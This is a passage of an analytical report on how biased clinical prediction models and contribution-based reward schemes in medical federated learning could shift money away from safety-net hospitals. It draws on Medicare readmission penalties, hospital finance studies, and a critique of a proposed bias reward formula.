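The published model predicted nearly the same readmission rate for low-income patients as for everyone else, although low-income patients were readmitted more often. After retraining, the model predicted a racial gap close to the actual one, but only about half of the income gap. Better coefficients may therefore fix part of the problem even without information about poverty.

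The comparison is rough because the actual rates cover all patients in the study, while the CMS predictions cover only a large group of general medical patients. Black patients were also younger than White patients, by an average of 7 years in Maryland and 12 years in Florida, and CMS designed the model for older people. The model is also not one of the six behind the readmissions penalties, though CMS builds those in a similar way.

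Still, the figures show roughly how large the error is. Taken at face value, they imply that a hospital treating only low-income patients would have a ratio about 10 percent higher than a hospital with the state's average mix, so the 18 percent in the worked example is probably somewhat high. Even the 10 percent may overstate the error, because it would include the effect of any worse care that low-income patients received.

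A penalty depends on the predicted total of readmissions, whereas error rates at a threshold matter for deciding whom to offer extra help. These error rates seem to show the opposite bias. In Florida, the published model missed 47 percent of the White patients who were readmitted and 28 percent of the Black patients who were, and it raised more false alarms for Black patients. Such differences are expected when a single threshold applies to two groups and one has more readmissions, even if the model predicts both groups' rates correctly.

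The AUROC was also higher for Black patients, at 0.68 versus 0.63 in Florida. A consortium that checked its model by AUROC might conclude that the model favours Black patients, even though a hospital paid according to its predictions could lose money for treating them.

### Social risk or worse care

Researchers disagree about whether CMS should add poverty and other social risks to its models. McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019) give the main argument for some form of correction in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method*. Poor patients may be sicker, live in worse conditions and have less support, none of which the hospital caused. A penalty then takes money from the hospitals that need it most and gives other hospitals a reason to avoid poor patients.

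Opponents of adjustment reply that poor patients often receive worse care. If the model predicted more readmissions for them, a hospital that discharged them without a proper plan would look normal. This concern is realistic. Mitchell (2024), in *Pay-for-Performance Programs May Only Exacerbate Pre-Existing Disparities, Analysis Finds*, notes that Black adults receive much of their care at a limited number of hospitals with few resources.

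Hospital records alone may not show how much of a difference in return rates comes from poverty and how much from the hospital. Suppose 16 percent of better-off patients return after treatment at a good hospital. Poverty adds 2 percentage points to a patient's risk, and a bad hospital adds another 2. If every poor patient goes to a bad hospital and everyone else goes to a good one, the records show return rates of 20 percent at bad hospitals and 16 percent at good ones. A model without poverty as an input attributes all 4 extra points to the bad hospitals, which overstates their effect by 2 points. A model that includes poverty could attribute all 4 to poverty, which would understate the hospitals' effect by 2 points and make them look average.

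Hospitals that treat both poor and better-off patients can help separate the causes. If poor patients return more often than better-off patients at the same hospital, poverty is a likely cause, although the hospital might also treat its poor patients worse. If both groups return more often than they would elsewhere, the hospital or its neighbourhood is the more likely cause.

Some evidence supports adjusting for social risk. *Using social risks to predict unplanned hospital readmission and emergency care* covers 156,690 admissions of US veterans, all within one public health system. After adjustment for age, sex and medical risk, the chance of an unplanned return was 9.1 percent for patients who lacked reliable access to food and 5.2 percent for those with no recorded social risk. Medical risk scores evidently leave out something important, though the study does not show how far better care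 could have reduced the difference.

*Effect of disability, homelessness, and neighborhood marginalization on risk adjustment* added these three factors to models for 544,805 admissions at 28 Ontario hospitals. The predictions for individual patients hardly improved, but five hospitals moved between the categories of below average, average and above average for 30-day readmissions. This suggests that an input can barely improve individual predictions and still change hospitals' rankings if the patients it affects are concentrated in a few hospitals.

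No hospital changed category for deaths in hospital or for readmissions within 7 days. This may be because early readmissions depend more on how well the hospital treated and discharged the patient, while later ones depend more on the patient's life at home. If so, there is a stronger case for adjusting a 30-day readmission measure than a measure of deaths in hospital.

Other evidence suggests that the hospitals themselves contribute to the worse outcomes. Wang and colleagues found that in Maryland hospitals where more than 70 percent of patients were Black, both White and Black patients had above-average readmission rates. Poverty could still be part of the reason, because these hospitals were in poor neighbourhoods and their White patients may also have been poor. Poverty at home is harder to connect to the higher penalties for hospital-acquired conditions, because patients develop these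 conditions in hospital. Some of the difference might arise because these hospitals treat sicker patients.

Leaving out social risk seems to penalise some hospitals for their patients' circumstances, while full adjustment would probably excuse some bad care. The argument that unadjusted penalties protect poor patients holds only if penalties improve care, and the evidence for that is weak. Mitchell reports that a study of 2,908 hospitals from 2008 to 2018 found that value-based purchasing did not narrow the gap in patient outcomes between hospitals with many Black patients and other hospitals, and that the gap grew among Black adults with pneumonia.

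Readmission rates can also miss unmet need. Wang and colleagues point out that some patients who should return to hospital don't, because they are unwilling to seek care in time or struggle to get it. This lowers the hospital's readmission rate. If poor patients are more likely to go without the care they need in this way, the lower rate offsets some of the disadvantage that safety-net hospitals face.

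### Comparison with similar hospitals

Congress chose a compromise in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Since fiscal 2019, CMS has sorted hospitals into five groups of similar size by the share of their Medicare stays that were for patients who also qualify for full Medicaid benefits. In the first year, that share was below 13.7 percent in the lowest group and above 31 percent in the highest. CMS kept the model and its expected numbers but replaced the threshold of 1 with the median ratio in each hospital's group.

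If the hospital in the worked example belongs to a group with a median ratio of 1.05, its excess falls from 0.18 to 0.13 and its cut from 0.88 to 0.63 percent, which saves it about $150,000 a year. If the model underestimated readmissions equally at every hospital in the group, the median would be 1.18 and the penalty would disappear.

The law also requires Medicare to save as much as it did before, so CMS multiplies the penalties by a common factor to make up any difference. Reducing penalties for some hospitals therefore increases them for others.

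McCarthy and colleagues calculated the effect for 3,173 hospitals by applying both rules to the same fiscal 2019 results. They had data for four of the six conditions.

| | Penalised, old rule | Penalised, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the most poor patients | 91.6% | 77.6% |
| The other four groups | 75.9% | 74.4% |

The new rule nearly closed the gap in how often hospitals lost money, and it reversed the gap in median penalties. In the group with the most poor patients, the median penalty fell from 0.46 percent of payments in fiscal 2018 to 0.28 percent in fiscal 2019. At other hospitals, it rose from 0.32 to 0.35 percent.

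Three quarters of hospitals lose money even though the threshold is the median, because CMS applies it to each condition separately and penalizes a hospital for even one ratio above it. If results for four conditions were independent, only one hospital in 16 would be below the median on all of them. In practice a hospital's results are related, so more hospitals avoid a penalty.

Grouping hospitals doesn't show whether poverty or worse care causes the higher ratios at hospitals with many poor patients, because it reduces their penalties in either case. The groups are also so broad that a hospital where poor patients account for 70 percent of stays may be in the same group as one where they account for 32 percent. The first hospital will still look worse if the model underestimates poor patients' risk. Within a group, each additional poor patient can still count against a hospital.

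The comparison by group still applies for fiscal 2027, but CMS has changed the data behind it. The measures now include patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, and cover two years instead of three, according to CMS's *FY 2026 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2025), a summary of that year's final rule.

The penalties will probably grow. According to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), readmissions after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will count towards them from fiscal 2030. HFMA reports an estimate that this would cost hospitals about $170 million, or $63,500 more for the average penalised hospital. The risk factors HFMA lists for the new measure include age, other illnesses, frailty and the severity of the infection, but not poverty.

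### The cancelled health equity adjustment

CMS had planned a different correction for value-based purchasing. From fiscal 2026, the health equity adjustment would have given bonus points to hospitals that scored well on quality while treating many patients with both Medicare and Medicaid. A hospital with many poor patients and bad results would have gained little or nothing, which answered the objection that adjustment excuses bad care. But the bonus would also have done little for a hospital whose scores were low only because the model underestimated its patients' risk.

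The adjustment never affected a payment, because CMS removed it in the final rule for fiscal 2026, the year it was due to start. Families USA (2025), a group that campaigns for access to healthcare, had opposed the removal and called the adjustment "a critical safeguard". In the fiscal 2027 rule, CMS revised five mortality measures but did not bring the adjustment back.

The fiscal 2026 rule also stopped requiring hospitals in a related reporting programme to disclose whether they screen patients for social needs and how many patients have such needs. Researchers might have used these data to help estimate how much of the difference in outcomes comes from patients' circumstances. Without them, they have to rely more on substitutes such as Medicaid status and zip code.

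Earlier research cited in *Changes to Racial Disparities in Readmission Rates* suggests that risk adjustment may not increase what Medicare pays safety-net hospitals. The paper argues that it is also necessary to find out which hospital practices reduce readmissions among Black patients.

### Payment set by predicted cost

An insurer can also pay a hospital the cost that a model predicts for its patients' care. If the prediction is too low, the hospital loses the difference. For example, if 1,000 patients cost $10,000 each and the model predicts $9,000 each, the hospital loses $1 million.

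Even an accurate cost prediction can cause harm if past spending was too low. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) describes commercial models that used future costs as a stand-in for future health needs. Black patients typically had lower costs because they were less likely to seek or receive care, so the models gave them the same risk scores as healthier White patients. This cut the number of Black patients selected for extra help by more than half. A payment based on the same prediction would cover only the care these patients used to get, so a hospital that gave them the care they needed would lose money.

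Medicare's payment scheme for joint replacements, which began in 2016, shows how penalties can fall more often on safety-net hospitals. CMS set a target price for the operation and recovery, and hospitals that spent more could owe money. According to *Equity Implications of Hospital Penalties*, 80 of the 91 safety-net hospitals (88 percent) required to take part in 2019 incurred a penalty. The paper's figures imply that 129 of the other 305 hospitals (42 percent) did.

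In 2018, CMS let low-cost hospitals leave the scheme, which raised the share penalised among those that remained. The difference between safety-net and other hospitals might arise because safety-net patients need more help after surgery, because their care is less efficient, or both. A version of the scheme will become mandatory nationwide in January 2028.

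## From lost income to equipment and care

Pandl and colleagues suggest in one sentence that lower payments could leave hospitals with worse equipment and so harm their patients. They could not test this because their simulated hospitals had no budgets. Studies of real hospitals support parts of the idea. US hospitals with many Black patients have less money and equipment than other hospitals, and some hospitals gave worse care after losing access to credit. But the reward differences in the simulation would probably change care very little unless the reward pool was very large or the hospital very poor.

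### Less income and less equipment

In 2019, 12 percent of hospitals provided half of all hospital stays for Black Medicare patients, according to *Upstream Factors Associated With Hospitalization in Black- and Minority-Serving Hospitals*. A payment rule that disadvantages these hospitals would therefore affect a large share of Black patients.

In *Inequality Set in Concrete*, Himmelstein and Himmelstein compared the assets of 4,476 US hospitals. They ranked the hospitals by the share of Black people among their Medicare inpatients and called the top tenth Black-serving. They defined Hispanic-serving hospitals the same way. The table shows dollars per patient-day (one patient in hospital for one day).

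| | Black-serving | Hispanic-serving | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and equipment, 2017 | $5,197 | $5,763 | $8,325 |
| New purchases, 2013 to 2017 | $1,242 | $1,738 | $3,092 |

Black-serving hospitals had 38 percent less in assets than other hospitals and spent 60 percent less on new purchases, so the gap in assets will probably widen. Some of the gap reflects differences in region, size, ownership, teaching status and urban or rural location. After adjustment for these, hospitals with many Black or Hispanic patients still had about $215,000 less in assets per bed.

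The services a hospital offers are better evidence of a difference in care than its spending, because a hospital can also spend money on things that do little for diagnosis, such as a larger lobby. Of 27 services that need expensive equipment, such as advanced imaging and heart surgery, hospitals with many Black or Hispanic patients were less likely to offer 19 and more likely to offer two, dialysis and MRI scans during operations.

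These hospitals also have less income. *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits* (Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein, 2022) found that Black-serving hospitals received $1,736 per patient-day for care between 2016 and 2018, while other hospitals received $2,213. Patient-days here include an allowance for outpatient care. Black-serving hospitals lost an average of $17 per patient-day, while the others made $126. Adjusting for how ill the patients were and for the type of hospital reduced the revenue gap to $283 and the profit gap to $111. Closing the revenue gap would have taken about $26 million per Black-serving hospital in 2018.

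Insurance explains part of the revenue gap, because Medicaid usually pays hospitals less than Medicare or private insurers do. When Himmelstein and colleagues also adjusted for the share of Medicaid patients, the revenue gap shrank by about a third, but the profit gap did not.

They caution that their results may not apply to all safety-net hospitals, many of which mainly treat patients who are not Black. *Safety Net Hospitals Face $22 Billion in Unpaid Costs* (2025), by the trade association America's Essential Hospitals, covers a group defined by its safety-net role. The association's members had a combined operating margin of −7 percent in 2023, compared with −2.3 percent at other hospitals. The association lobbies for more funding, so it has a reason to stress its members' losses.

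These gaps suggest how a small loss could grow, although none of them comes from a contribution score. Himmelstein and Himmelstein explain that hospitals now pay for most buildings and equipment from past profits, or with loans repaid from future profits. A hospital that makes no profit therefore struggles to buy equipment. It may then be unable to offer the heart procedures and other lucrative services that would make it profitable.

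Buildings and equipment are ageing even at better-off hospitals. HFMA reports that the average age of buildings and equipment at non-profit hospitals with a Fitch credit rating rose from 10.6 years in 2013 to 12.7 years in fiscal 2024. Better operating results and investment returns have helped these hospitals start spending more on new equipment, which hospitals without profits or investments cannot easily do.

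Public money can add to such differences. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government distributed some relief according to each provider's past Medicare payments. CEPR, an economic policy think tank, objects that this favoured wealthier hospitals over those that depend on Medicaid. The government also gave extra relief to safety-net hospitals and to hospitals with many COVID-19 patients. *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* reports that hospitals with extra relief received about $101,000 per bed in total, compared with about $45,000 for those with only basic relief. A government can therefore offset a formula that favours wealthier hospitals, at least for a while.

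### What hospitals did after losing money

Poor hospitals may give worse care for reasons other than lack of money. Bad management, for example, could both lose a hospital money and worsen its care. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which some hospitals lost money for reasons unrelated to the quality of their care.

The stock market collapse of 2008 was one such event, because it sharply reduced the assets of non-profit hospitals. Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017), in *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?*, found no evidence that these hospitals spent less on treating patients. The average hospital didn't raise its prices either, though hospitals with a lot of market power did. Hospitals dropped some services but kept the profitable ones. Patients who needed an unprofitable service may therefore have been worse off, even if treatment stayed the same for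 everyone else.

Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2024), in *Merchants of Death*, found that patients fared worse after hospitals lost access to credit. They used bank stress tests, in which regulators check whether a bank could survive a severe recession. A tested bank may lend less afterwards, which affects the hospitals that borrow from it regardless of how good their care is. Affected hospitals used their resources more intensively, but their care worsened on several measures. Readmissions and deaths both rose significantly, after adjustment for patients' risk.

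The type of owner also seems to matter. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Nonprofits Save Lives under Financial Stress?*, examined hospitals that had trouble raising debt during the 2008 financial crisis, focusing on those with large long-term loans that happened to fall due as the crisis began. Mortality rose at for-profit hospitals, including among patients with public insurance or high-risk diagnoses, but did not rise significantly at non-profit hospitals.

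Dranove and colleagues also studied non-profits and found little change in treatment, which fits this pattern. But their result may not be very reassuring for safety-net hospitals. Black-serving hospitals are more often for-profit than other hospitals (32 percent versus 26 percent) and less often non-profit (37 percent versus 52 percent). They also earn less than half as much from investments per patient-day, so they probably have smaller reserves to draw on after a loss.

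Medicare's penalties resemble a low reward more closely, since both depend on a measured score. If penalties weakened hospitals enough to cause more readmissions, those hospitals would pay larger penalties later. Banerjee and colleagues' figures for 2013 to 2016 show little sign of this, since safety-net hospitals' average penalty did not rise relative to other hospitals'. But the programme also gave hospitals a reason to improve, which could have hidden a small harm.

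The gap in outcomes that Mitchell describes grew for Black adults with pneumonia under value-based purchasing, but that doesn't show that lost income caused the change. These studies also tracked patients' outcomes but not hospitals' budgets, so they cannot show whether a penalised hospital bought fewer scanners or hired fewer nurses.

Hospitals' reactions to recent Medicaid cuts suggest what they give up first when they lose income. A law signed in July 2025 will sharply reduce federal spending on Medicaid, and *Medicaid Cuts and the Financial Viability of Urban, Safety-Net Hospitals*, by Enumah, Phelan and colleagues, examined which hospitals it puts most at risk. Fierce Healthcare's *Many urban safety-net hospitals threatened by OBBBA's Medicaid cuts* reported that leaders of such hospitals described rushed plans, made well before the money stopped, to cut services, freeze hiring and pause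 spending on the upkeep of buildings and equipment. It is therefore plausible that lost income leads to worse equipment, but these hospitals expected losses far larger than a typical penalty.

### How large would the loss be?

The answer depends mostly on the size of the reward pool, and any figure is a guess because medical consortia rarely pay by contribution. Suppose a drug company pays six hospitals $6 million a year for a shared model, so that one MU is worth $100,000. This is probably generous. The comparison uses a hospital with 400 beds, 100,000 inpatient days a year and $60 million in base payments from Medicare.

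In the simulation, the largest gap between a hospital with only young patients and one with only old patients was 0.55 MU, in the MIMIC-CXR pair. The town hospital in this report's opening example received 3 MU less than an equal share. The table compares both sums with the average readmissions penalty, 0.48 percent of payments, and with spending on new assets.

| | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Gap in reward between young and old patients' hospitals | 55,000 |
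| Town hospital's shortfall | 300,000 |
| Average readmissions penalty | 288,000 |
| New assets, at the rate of Black-serving hospitals | 25 million |
| New assets, at the rate of other hospitals | 62 million |

The last two rows use Himmelstein and Himmelstein's purchase figures, on the assumption that each figure is a five-year total divided by one year's patient-days and that the hospital spreads its purchases evenly over the five years. The first assumption is consistent with the hospitals' total assets.

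The simulated gap is about 0.2 percent of what a Black-serving hospital of this size would spend on new assets. It would match the average readmissions penalty only if the pool held about $32 million a year. Himmelstein and colleagues found a revenue gap of $26 million per hospital, almost 500 times the simulated gap. Anyone who wants to improve equipment at safety-net hospitals would therefore do better to start with what insurers pay for ordinary care.

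The town hospital's $300,000 shortfall is more serious, at 1.2 percent of its yearly spending on new assets. At a smaller hospital, with 40 beds and 10,000 patient-days, the same shortfall would be 12 percent. The town hospital is an invented example, but theory suggests that gaps could exceed those in the simulation if the disfavoured patients were a small minority or the hospitals differed in size.

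A loss is also a larger share of a hospital's profit than of its spending. Median profit was $8 per patient-day at Black-serving hospitals and $64 at other hospitals. If the 400-bed hospital earns as much from outpatients as from inpatients, its 100,000 inpatient days count as 200,000 patient-days in these figures. At $8 a day, it makes $1.6 million a year. The average readmissions penalty would be 18 percent of that profit, and the simulated gap in reward would be 3 percent. At $64 a day, the same penalty would be about 2 percent of profit.

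Losses much above $300,000 are also uncommon in value-based purchasing. Only 5 percent of hospitals lost more than $350,000 under the program in 2019, according to *The geography of Medicare's hospital value‐based purchasing in relation to market demographics*.

A low reward also differs from a penalty because it can leave a hospital better off. If a drug company funds the pool, the hospital with only old patients still receives about $700,000 a year that it did not have before. As long as this covers its costs of taking part, it could buy a new X-ray machine, though the other hospital could buy a slightly better one. The natural experiments studied hospitals that became poorer, so they provide little evidence about this case.

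They are more relevant if the hospitals fund the pool themselves. Each hospital would then pay in $1 million a year. In the 100/0 split by age, the two NIH hospitals would each lose about $160,000.

### From money back to data

The harm would only repeat itself if the lost money made the hospital's data worse, most obviously by leaving it with an old scanner. In the earlier example of six equal hospitals, the sixth had a noisy scanner and received 6.3 MU. With the same scanner as the others, it would receive an equal share, 10 MU, which is $370,000 more a year. If a new scanner costs $200,000, it would pay for itself in about seven months once the hospital had collected enough new scans.

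A hospital that could borrow $200,000 would therefore buy the scanner and escape the loop. The low payment keeps a hospital in the loop only if it can't borrow or doesn't know that its scanner is the problem. Both are more likely at a poor hospital, since lenders want to see profits and a hospital can't tell from its contribution score why the score is low. But if the score is low because the patients are old or few, a new scanner won't raise it much.

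Hospitals face a similar choice about correcting labels. If a radiologist costs $200 an hour and needs one minute to recheck a scan, rechecking 35,000 scans costs about $117,000. In Pandl and colleagues' test of labelling errors, the NIH hospital lost 2.2 MU, or $221,000, so correcting its labels would be worth the money. The MIMIC-CXR hospital lost $116,000 and would roughly break even. The CheXpert hospital lost $84,000, so it would lose money by correcting its labels unless it could use the corrected ones for several years.

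The hospital would also have to pay the radiologist before it received any money, because the consortium pays only after training is finished. A rich hospital can easily wait, but one with a hiring freeze probably can't spare a radiologist for 583 hours, even if the work would pay off in the end.

Hospitals also need staff and data to test how well a model works on their own patients. Without such tests, a hospital may not notice that the shared model misses more disease in its patients, and it has little basis for disputing a low score. Nong and colleagues published a study in January 2025 based on a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, 65 percent of which used predictive models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61 percent of the hospitals using models checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent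 checked them for bias. Hospitals that had higher profit margins or developed their own models were more likely to run these checks, and Nong and colleagues warned of a "rich-get-richer" effect.

In the same survey, the share of users that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 57 percent in 2024. Small hospitals may still find such work hard even if they have the staff. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examined a model used at an academic hospital in Tennessee and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural areas. As its title indicates, smaller centres struggle to produce models whose predicted risks match the actual rates of disease.

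Some hospitals don't use predictive models, and they may be unlikely to join a consortium. Chen and Yan (2025), in *Hospital Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Adoption by Neighborhood Deprivation*, divided hospitals into four groups using an index of deprivation in the area they serve, based on income, education, employment and housing. Hospitals serving the most deprived areas were 10 percentage points less likely to use such models than those serving the least deprived, after adjustment for size, ownership, rural location and other factors.

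However, they also found that hospitals in counties with a larger Black population were more likely to use predictive models, by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the Black share of the population. Among hospitals that used models, those in the most deprived areas used them for about as many purposes as the rest. Poverty and race therefore do not have the same effect here, and the main obstacle seems to be starting to use models at all.

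In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 81 percent of 2,203 hospitals used some kind of AI by 2025, and about two thirds used predictive AI. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 percentage points less likely to use predictive AI, and those with the highest profit margins were more likely to use it. The 6-point gap can't be directly compared with the earlier 10-point gap, because the two studies used different measures of deprivation and compared different groups.

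Belonging to a hospital chain made much more difference. Hospitals in a chain were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than independent hospitals. A poor hospital in a large chain may therefore have better access to models and technical staff than a richer independent one. A consortium could provide some of the same help.

### How far the loop could go

Whether a shortfall stays small or grows depends on how strongly lost money affects later payments. Let $d_0$ be the yearly shortfall that comes from the hospital's patients alone. Suppose that every dollar of yearly shortfall eventually makes the data so much worse that the yearly payment falls by another $k$ dollars. If $k$ is below 1, the shortfall settles at

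$$d = \frac{d_0}{1-k}$$

If the first shortfall is $300,000, the hospital ends up about $333,000 a year short with $k = 0.1$ and $600,000 a year short with $k = 0.5$. If $k$ is 1 or more, its payment keeps falling until it receives nothing.

No one has measured $k$. It is probably small if the hospital spreads the loss over its whole budget, since little of it would then come out of imaging. It could be much larger if the imaging department depends on the rewards to replace its scanners and pay for labelling. A consortium could lower $k$ by lending members the money for a scanner or by paying for labelling in advance.

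Nobody has observed the whole loop, from a biased model to lower pay, worse equipment, worse data and lower pay again. The closest parallel is Medicare's readmissions programme, which cuts the income of hospitals with too many readmissions. Aghamolla and colleagues showed that hospitals can have more readmissions after banks lend them less. But reduced lending is a different kind of loss from a penalty, and safety-net hospitals showed no growing disadvantage over the first four years of penalties.

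To observe the loop in federated learning, researchers would have to spend several years tracking each hospital's payments, spending on scanners and labelling, and scan quality in a consortium that pays by contribution. They would also have to compare these hospitals with similar ones outside the consortium, because a poor hospital's equipment may fall behind whether or not it takes part. Yidu Cloud's system in China, which has used contribution scores since 2021, might be a place to start if its hospitals are paid according to those scores.

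## Paying a consortium's members to reduce bias

In *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning*, Pandl and colleagues propose a bias reward that increases with how much a hospital's data reduces the model's bias. In their simulation, this reward more than reversed the gap in pay between hospitals with young and old patients. But a consortium should fix the formula before using it. The formula can pay a hospital for useless data, and it gives the same credit for making the model worse for the favoured group as for making it better for the disfavoured one.

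Researchers usually pursue bias reduction and fair payment separately. For example, Mukhtiar and colleagues' survey covers FairFed, which narrows gaps between demographic groups by changing how the server combines updates, and RRAFL, which uses reputation and auctions to pay participants fairly relative to one another.

### How the bias reward works

The calculation reuses the sub-groups of hospitals from the accuracy reward:

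1. For every sub-group $S$, the server measures the model's bias $b(S)$, which is its AUROC for young patients minus its AUROC for old ones.
2. It calculates each hospital's Shapley value for this gap, $\beta_i$. A positive value means that the hospital's data push the model in favour of the young. The values add up to the full model's bias, $B$.
3. It reduces the pool $P$ in proportion to the bias, so the hospitals share $P(1-|B|)$.
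4. It finds the hospital $w$ that pushes the model furthest in the direction of its actual bias.
5. It pays each hospital in proportion to its distance from $w$.

With $N$ hospitals, the payment is

$$R_i = \frac{\beta_w - \beta_i}{N\beta_w - B}\; P\,(1-|B|)$$

where the denominator is the sum of all the distances.

Suppose three hospitals train a model with a bias of 5 points in favour of the young. Hospital X has mostly young patients and contributes 4 points. Hospital Y contributes 2, and hospital Z, with mostly old patients, contributes −1. A pool of 60 MU pays out 57. X gets nothing because it contributes most to the bias. Y's contribution is 2 points below X's and Z's is 5 points below, so Y gets 16.3 MU and Z gets 40.7.

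The simulated hospitals' scores mostly reflected which patients they had. In the 100/0 split by sex, every hospital with patients of only one sex shifted the model in favour of that sex.

### Combining the pools

Pandl and colleagues want to pay hospitals for accuracy as well as low bias. Their scheme has three pools of 60 MU each, for accuracy, low sex bias and low age bias, and a hospital receives the sum of its three payments.

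The MIMIC-CXR hospitals in the 100/0 split by age show what a bias pool does to the pay gap. Pandl and colleagues did not add up the payments for this split, but the parts are in the article:

| MU | Young patients only | Old patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | 7.58 | 7.03 |
| Age bias reward | 4.05 | 9.68 |
| Total with equal pools | 11.62 | 16.71 |
| Total with a bias pool of 5.8 MU | 7.97 | 7.97 |

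The hospital with young patients earns 8 percent more than the other hospital when the consortium pays only for accuracy, but 30 percent less when the pools for accuracy and for reducing bias are the same size. The two hospitals would earn the same if the bias pool were about a tenth as large as the accuracy pool.

No single pool size works for every pair of hospitals. A bias pool of 2.1 MU would be enough for the pair with accuracy rewards of 6.92 and 6.66 MU. The third pair already had almost no gap, so a pool of 5.8 MU would leave the hospital with old patients 1.3 MU ahead. Equalising the totals for all young-patient and all old-patient hospitals would take a pool of 1.8 MU.

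Equal pools also don't give accuracy and low bias equal weight. In this split the accuracy pool pays out 37 MU and the bias pool pays out 57, because a typical model is far from perfect accuracy but close to zero bias. Each further patient characteristic adds another pool, so with pools for age, sex, race and insurance, accuracy would have only a fifth of the money. A pool for race would also need complete records of patients' race, but most institutions that audit their models lack complete demographic data (Tomar, 2025, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*).

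Pandl and colleagues let the hospitals choose the weights. That could be a problem if most of the hospitals treat mainly favoured patients, since those hospitals would earn more with a small bias pool. An outside funder might choose the weights more fairly.

The right size for the pool also depends on its purpose. A pool of 5.8 MU would compensate the hospital with old patients, but it might be too small to persuade anyone to collect and label more scans of old people. The simulation can't test this, because its hospitals don't react to their payments.

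The article's example of the combined scheme uses the "as is" split by sex and contains an arithmetic error. It gives a total of 24.85 MU for each hospital it labels CheXpert, but the parts (4.961, 11.284 and 13.736) add up to 29.98. The 2022 preprint has the same total. The CheXpert hospitals rank first with either figure, since the MIMIC-CXR hospitals receive 23.56 MU and those labelled NIH receive 21.08.

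The parts may be wrong too. The six payments for low age bias add up to only 48.9 MU, which would imply a bias of about 19 points, several times the gap in the 100/0 split. The article also seems to have swapped the names NIH and CheXpert in the bias rewards, as it did in the accuracy rewards. Pandl and colleagues report that the CheXpert hospitals pushed the model in favour of women, the direction of its overall bias, so these hospitals should have received the lowest sex bias reward, but the article gives it to the NIH hospitals.

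### Faults in the formula

The most serious fault is that a hospital can earn money without contributing anything. Suppose a fourth hospital joins X, Y and Z with images that have no effect on any model. Its Shapley value for bias is zero, which is 4 points away from X's, so it receives 20.7 MU, while Y, which trained on real patients, receives 10.4 MU. The accuracy pool would pay the fourth hospital nothing, but the bias reward encourages the free riding that payments are supposed to prevent.

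Pandl and colleagues mention scaling the payments as a possible fix, so that a hospital with no effect on bias makes no profit. They left this to future research, partly because the scaled payments might not use up the whole pool.

A second fault is that the shares don't depend on how large the bias is. If every contribution in the example were a hundred times smaller, the bias would be 0.05 points, which hardly matters to any patient. X would still get nothing, and Z would get 42.8 MU, slightly more than before. In the simulation, the sex bias in the 100/0 split was also small, only about 0.2 points, yet the three men's hospitals received 34.7 MU for low bias and the three women's hospitals received 25.2 MU. The men's hospitals had already earned more for accuracy, so the bias reward widened the gap.

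When the bias is close to zero, its direction can also depend on chance, and a small change can affect which members receive most of the pool. If Z contributes −5.9 points instead of −1, the model favours the young by 0.1 points and Z earns 49.9 MU. If Z contributes −6.1 points, the model favours the old by 0.1 points, and Z becomes the largest contributor to the bias and earns nothing.

Hospitals therefore can't know before training whether they will gain or lose. Pandl and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest research on predicting the bias, so that hospitals could decide early whether to stay. Scores from each round of training might serve as a warning. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (Kuznetsov and Wang, 2026) calculates such scores by comparing hospitals' updates with an update that the server makes from its own validation data. These scores measure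 usefulness, not bias, but a server could track the AUROC gap in the same way. However, an early warning might lead the hospitals with favoured patients to leave, and the model would then lose their data.

Another problem is that the hospital that contributes most to bias always gets nothing from the bias pool. The averages don't show this because that hospital changed between the 40 runs, but a real consortium may train its model only once. If an outside funder pays for the pools, that hospital still gets its accuracy reward, but if the hospitals fund the pools themselves, it can lose a lot. In the 100/0 split by age, each hospital would pay 15.7 MU into the two pools after refunds. On average, the MIMIC-CXR hospital with young patients would lose 4.1 MU and the one with old patients would gain 1.0 MU. A children's hospital in this position could not avoid the loss, because it can't change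 its patients' ages.

A different formula would remove several of these faults. The consortium could subtract the bias from the model's performance before calculating any Shapley values:

$$V(S) = G(S) - \lambda\,|b(S)|$$

Here $G(S)$ is how far above chance the model performs, and $\lambda$ is how many points of overall AUROC the consortium would give up to narrow the gap by one point. The consortium would then divide a single pool in proportion to each hospital's Shapley value for $V$.

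Under this rule, a hospital whose data have no effect gets nothing, and a small bias has a small effect on the total. The direction of the bias no longer matters, because the formula uses its absolute value. If each sub-group's bias is the sum of its members' contributions and $\lambda$ is 1, the change from −5.9 to −6.1 lowers Z's score by only 0.13 points. The hospitals would still have to agree on $\lambda$. A hospital that adds a lot of bias could also get a negative score, which the consortium might treat as zero.

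### Levelling down

A consortium can close a gap by improving the model for old patients or by making it worse for young ones. Suppose the AUROC is 0.85 for young patients and 0.80 for old ones. Raising the AUROC for old patients to 0.85 or lowering it for young patients to 0.80 would reduce the bias to zero, and the bias pool would pay out 60 MU in either case. Even a model that guesses at random would earn the 60 MU, because it performs equally badly for both groups.

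Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They object when the better-served group loses something and nobody else gains from it, as when a model misses more pneumonia in the young without catching more in the old. The objection doesn't apply if a hospital gives more of its limited specialist appointments to old patients, because they benefit from what young patients lose. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justified in practice and is especially hard to defend in medicine, where accuracy is valuable in itself.

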